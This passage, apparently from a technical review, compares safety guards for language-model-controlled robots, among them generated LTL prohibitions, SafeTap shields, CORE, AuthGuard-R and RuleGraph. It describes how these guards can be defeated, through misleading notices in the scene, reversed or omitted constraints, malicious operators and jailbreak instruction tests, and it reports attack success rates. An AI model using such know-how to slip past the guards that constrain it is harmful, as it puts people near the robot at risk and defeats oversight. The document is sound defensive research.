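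The reversed constraint `G(goto(lab))` still passes this test. It can't make the robot move, but it leaves the lab as the only place to go. A stricter format also solves that problem. The translator returns a plain list of commands to forbid, and software turns each one into `G(!...)`, so the translator can't reverse a rule, misplace a bracket or write a demand. Nine of the ten elementary constraints in RoboGuard's bomb example already have this form. For the tenth, the doorway constraint, the designer would have to supply a fixed pattern, and the translator would only name the doorways.

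Some demands are necessary, though. A robot that switches on an oven should have to switch it off again, and stopping halfway is not safe. Under this restriction, people have to write such demands in advance, so the robot isn't required to turn off an appliance they didn't think of.

The translator could also still restrict the robot too much. Joining formulas by "and" can only remove plans, and the proof doesn't limit how many. A translator that forbids every command passes all these tests, and false warning signs could lead it to forbid more than it should. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorizing a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position and requesting help. If generated prohibitions couldn't block those actions, a false alarm wouldn't strand the robot. But the robot might then return to its safe position through a corridor that the translator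 had closed for a good reason.

### Shields built from hand-written rules

A designer can also keep language models away from the rules altogether. Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, do this for a simulated four-legged robot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turns a command such as "trot slowly and turn left" into a string of 17 bits that sets the gait, speed, direction and posture. A program called a *shield* then replaces the action if it would break a rule. People write the rules in a form of LTL that can compare numbers, for example

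`G(terrain = slippery -> speed <= 3)`

Before the robot starts, software builds the shield by treating the problem as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step the environment sets the terrain, slope and other conditions, and the robot chooses an action. The software looks for a strategy that obeys the rules whatever the environment does. If none exists, the construction fails, and the designer learns before deployment that the rules are contradictory. While the robot runs, the shield allows any action from which the strategy can still continue and replaces any other action with a safe one.

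In 480 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, Rodríguez and Sánchez counted 495 violations without the shield when people gave the commands and 560 when a language model did, but none with the shield. This is expected if the shield works as designed, because it enforces the same rules that define a violation and gets its readings from the simulator. The shield's effect on performance is more informative. When the commands were deliberately odd, such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield intervened about 7 percent of the time, and the robot's average speed level fell from 10.95 to 7.08 on a scale from 0 to 15.

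This design still relies on the rules, the sensors and any assumptions about the environment, such as a limit on how much the slope can change in one step. It describes the surroundings in only 20 bits, which cover terrain, slope, obstacle distance, wind, battery and disturbances. Those bits can't represent a person or a wet-floor sign. To add either, engineers would need a new field, a new rule and a new shield.

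Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, use a language model, but only during design. The model turns the text of a machinery safety standard, ISO 13849-1, into a condition that engineers verify and fixed software enforces:

d ≥ v_max · T_stop + d_offset

Here *d* is the distance between the person and the robot, v_max is the highest speed at which they can approach each other, T_stop is the system's reaction time, and d_offset is one and a half times the braking distance. In an invented example where v_max is 2 meters per second, the reaction time is 0.1 seconds and the braking distance is 0.2 meters, the robot must stop when a person is within half a meter.

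Translating in advance gives engineers time to check the result, and it keeps text from the robot's surroundings out of the prompt. The system still relies on an image model to find the person. Two computers run the check in parallel in case one fails, but this doesn't help if the condition is wrong, because both would enforce the same wrong condition.

### CORE: constraints from the camera

The RoboGuard team has also tried having the language model work more directly from the robot's surroundings. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, which needs no map and no list of specific rules.

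1. A vision-language model, Gemma 3 27B, looks at the camera image and lists safe and unsafe regions using four operators. `ON(floor)` marks the floor, `NEAR(table)` the table itself, `AROUND(wet_floor_sign)` the area around a sign, and `BETWEEN(cone)` the gaps in a row of cones.
2. An image-segmentation model finds the pixels for each region. The software takes everything marked safe and removes everything marked unsafe.
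3. Depth data places the result on a floor grid with cells 20 centimeters wide. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the observations of it were safe.
4. A *control barrier function* adjusts the robot's speed and direction as little as possible while keeping it inside the safe area.

If *h* is the distance in meters to the edge of the safe area, CORE requires

dh/dt ≥ −0.25 h

so the robot may approach the edge at up to 0.5 meters per second from 2 meters away, at 0.1 from 40 centimeters away, and not at all once it gets there. The constraint applies to the robot's position, so `inspect` gives it no way around a ban on `goto`.

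In 30 simulated trials that steered the robot toward a hazard, CORE prevented the violation in 28. A version that used rules a language model wrote before seeing the scene prevented only 5, which is good evidence that looking at the scene matters. On a real Boston Dynamics Spot, CORE prevented 13 of 15 violations.

CORE's theorem bounds the chance that the robot ever enters an unsafe area. Unlike RoboGuard's, it covers mistakes by the model, but only as an average rate of missed hazards. Ravichandran and colleagues measured that rate on 100 images from their own test environments. Gemma identified unsafe regions correctly in 85 percent of cases, and they assumed 75 percent to be cautious. The robot gets about three looks at a hazard before reaching it. The chance of missing it every time is 0.25³, or about 1.6 percent, if the misses are independent, but 25 percent if whatever hides the hazard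 in one look hides it in all three.

The paper's main text guarantees that the robot will complete 90 percent of its trips safely and says that a third of the permitted risk is reserved for scenes in which the model fails completely. The appendix sets that reserve to zero and describes the assumption as "not conservative". A reserve large enough to cover the measured misses lowers the guarantee to 75 percent. The appendix also assumes that the model takes about 3 seconds per image, but the measured average was 4.4 seconds, which leaves time for only two complete looks. The calibration tested only the model's list of regions, but most of the failures on the real robot came from locating hazards wrongly. The simulated trials don't confirm the 90 percent figure either, because two failures in 30 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22 percent.

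The guarantee also doesn't account for an attacker. A misleading notice stays in view each time the robot looks, so the misses it causes wouldn't be independent. CORE's model also sees the notice's text, which RoboGuard's detector mostly filters out.

### AuthGuard-R: did anyone authorize this action?

AuthGuard-R, a system proposed by Chepuri and Srivastava, adds a check that doesn't depend on recognizing hazards. Before the robot starts, software turns the operator's request into a structured *mission* that identifies the robot and lists the permitted actions, objects, regions, numerical limits and expiry time. The operator confirms the mission and signs it cryptographically. One gate then compares each proposed action with the signed mission. A separate safety gate, which could be RoboGuard, checks whether the action is dangerous. The robot acts only if both gates accept, so the same argument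 about "and" applies.

The mission limits the damage from a bad translation because AuthGuard-R forbids whatever the mission doesn't permit. RoboGuard, by contrast, permits anything that its list of prohibitions leaves out. If a delivery mission covers only the public corridor, AuthGuard-R keeps the robot out of the lab even if the translation omits the rule that closes the lab.

AuthGuard-R also labels each piece of information with its source. Text from the camera may describe the surroundings, but only the operator or a supervisor can change the destination. A notice that a nurse station has closed may lead the planner to propose another, but the gate will reject the proposal until someone signs a new mission.

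The gate rejected all 109 unauthorized actions that the planners proposed in the 240 attack trials, including 86 proposed by Qwen2.5 7B. It also accepted all seven harmless actions in a separate test. These preliminary results show that the software applied the missions correctly to actions written as data. The study used no robot or simulator, and an unauthorized action is by definition one that the gate should reject, so the results don't measure how well the gate would resist attacks on a robot.

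An early run showed that errors can still enter through the mission. The robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission didn't include that condition, so the gate accepted an unjustified return. Once the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. A language model may draft the mission, so translation errors can occur here too, although a person sees the draft before it takes effect.

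Signatures also don't protect against a malicious operator. RoboGuard's attack tests involve a user who wants the robot to do harm, and that user may well be authorized to sign missions. Chepuri and Srivastava include the safety gate among the components that must be correct, so if RoboGuard is used as that gate, its translator remains a root of trust.

### RuleGraph: several judges and no formulas

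RuleGraph, the system that Taheri and colleagues built, dispenses with temporal logic. GPT-4o receives six general principles, the map and the robot's skills, and writes rules in plain English, such as "never touch a person while holding a knife". As in RoboGuard, the model doesn't see the user's instruction at this point. It then works through the instruction:

1. It splits the instruction into parts and labels each one legitimate or illegitimate.
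2. It selects the rules that are relevant to the instruction, and drops any that would make a legitimate part impossible.
3. It writes a safe goal from the legitimate parts and checks that goal for danger.
4. It makes a separate plan for each remaining rule. A judge checks each plan, and the model revises it up to a fixed limit.
5. It merges the plans, usually two at a time, until one plan satisfies all the rules.

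The judge never receives the planner's explanation of why a plan is safe, so a persuasive excuse can't influence it. But the instruction still affects which rules the judge applies. If the model mistakes a harmful step for a legitimate one, it may drop the rule that forbids that step. Its prompt slightly encourages this mistake by telling it to reject a part only on positive evidence of harm. Reviewed rules that the system could never drop would prevent this, but they would also block some legitimate requests.

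No attack succeeded against RuleGraph with the 70 RoboGuard prompts or with Compound. It handled 98.6 percent of the RoboGuard instructions and 83.5 percent of the Compound instructions correctly, and completed all 40 instructions in a separate harmless set. It also had no failures when the attacker could see its intermediate decisions. The developers ran these tests themselves, and none put hostile text in the scene. No successes in 70 attempts is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 4 percent.

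The separate plans probably explain only a small part of this. When Taheri and colleagues made a single plan for all the rules, 2 of the 97 Compound attacks succeeded, which could be chance, and the share of correct results fell to 67 percent. That share was 16.5 percent for the version of RoboGuard they tested, so most of the gain in usefulness seems to come from dividing the instruction and keeping the harmless parts.

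RuleGraph provides no proof, because language models make all the safety decisions. A simulator checks only whether a plan is physically possible. The extra steps also take time. Even with three rules, making and judging the plans takes about ten model calls unless some of the plans are identical.

### Restricting the words and describing effects

The fixed list of object labels keeps an attacker's sentences off the map, but a hazard with no label on the list is also left off or appears under a misleading name, such as "bottle" for a gas cylinder. Treating every unfamiliar object as dangerous would solve this, but the robot might then have few places left to go in a cluttered building.

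If the robot needs to use written notices in its surroundings, a designer could run the translator twice, once on the labels alone and once on the full map, and enforce both sets of prohibitions. A sign about a chemical spill could then add a prohibition, but a note about a mannequin couldn't remove one, because the note wouldn't be in the first run's input. This would double the model calls and wouldn't stop false alarms. There seems to be no published test of the idea.

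Propositions about the robot's position, like those in the Safety Chip, prevent a different kind of error. In the made-up scene, `G(!at(lab))` alone would replace the three constraints that keep the robot away from the person. To check a plan against it, the software starts from the robot's current state, works out the effect of each command, and feeds the resulting states to the automaton.

Taheri and colleagues wrote such a list of effects for the nine skills in Compound, but used it only to check whether plans were possible. In the list, an object the robot grabs is no longer in or on anything. A rule that the carbon monoxide detector must stay on its outlet would therefore have blocked `grab(co_detector)`, whatever the robot did next. But the translator would still have had to infer that the detector's position matters, because the list doesn't include the fact that the detector stops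 working elsewhere.

The guarantee then depends on the list of effects. Yang and colleagues say that the Safety Chip detects every violation in advance only if its model of how actions change the world is perfect. Engineers have to extend the list for every new skill, and the checker can't detect side effects they leave out.

### Asking a person before loosening the rules

The Safety Chip requires an expert to approve every formula, which is too slow for a map that changes all the time, but only changes that allow new plans need approval. Software can compare a new formula with the one in force. If the new formula allows no plan that the old one forbids, the robot can adopt it immediately, because it is at least as strict. If it does allow such a plan, the robot keeps the old formula until someone approves the change. For example, the ban takes effect as soon as a person walks into the store,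 but it stays in force after the person leaves until someone lifts it.

Between approvals, the robot therefore never gains permissions, even if an attacker controls the translator. But in a busy building, people would gradually close one room after another, so the fixed program that tracks people would have to lift its own bans automatically. A formula also doesn't restrict rooms that weren't on the map when someone approved it, so the robot may enter all of them unless new rooms start out closed. If they start out closed, the robot can't explore without help.

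The reviewer also has to understand the change. Yang and colleagues require someone who knows LTL, and suggest a question-and-answer system for untrained users as future work. A list of forbidden commands is easier to review, because the software can report that the robot would now be allowed into the lab. Chepuri and Srivastava require more approvals for riskier actions: one person for ordinary movement, two for a restricted area, and a larger group for actions such as disabling a safety interlock. They expect that waiting for supervisors may take longer than any of the computing. The published tests of these systems don't seem to measure how often reviewers approve a wrong formula.

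### What happens when the robot meets an unfamiliar hazard

These protections all have drawbacks when the robot enters a scene nobody planned for. Suppose it comes to a storeroom with a leaking gas cylinder, and no one has written a rule about gas. The table shows how each design would probably respond.

| Design | What still has to be right | Response to the cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules plus generated prohibitions | The translator, for anything the fixed rules omit | Keeps away if the translator recognizes the danger from the map |
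| SafeTap | Hand-written rules and sensor readings | Treats it as an ordinary obstacle until engineers add gas to the model |
| CORE | The vision model, segmentation and depth data | Keeps away if the vision model recognizes the danger from the image |
| AuthGuard-R | The signed mission and a separate safety gate | Stays out if the mission excludes the storeroom, and otherwise depends on the safety gate |
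| RuleGraph | A series of judgments by a language model | Keeps away if the model writes a suitable rule and doesn't drop it later |
| Fixed labels | The list and the detector | Overlooks the danger unless a label on the list suggests it |
| Propositions about effects | The list of effects, and whoever writes the rules | Can enforce a ban on the storeroom for every command, but someone or something has to write the ban |
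| Approval before loosening | The reviewer | Waits outside if new rooms start out closed |
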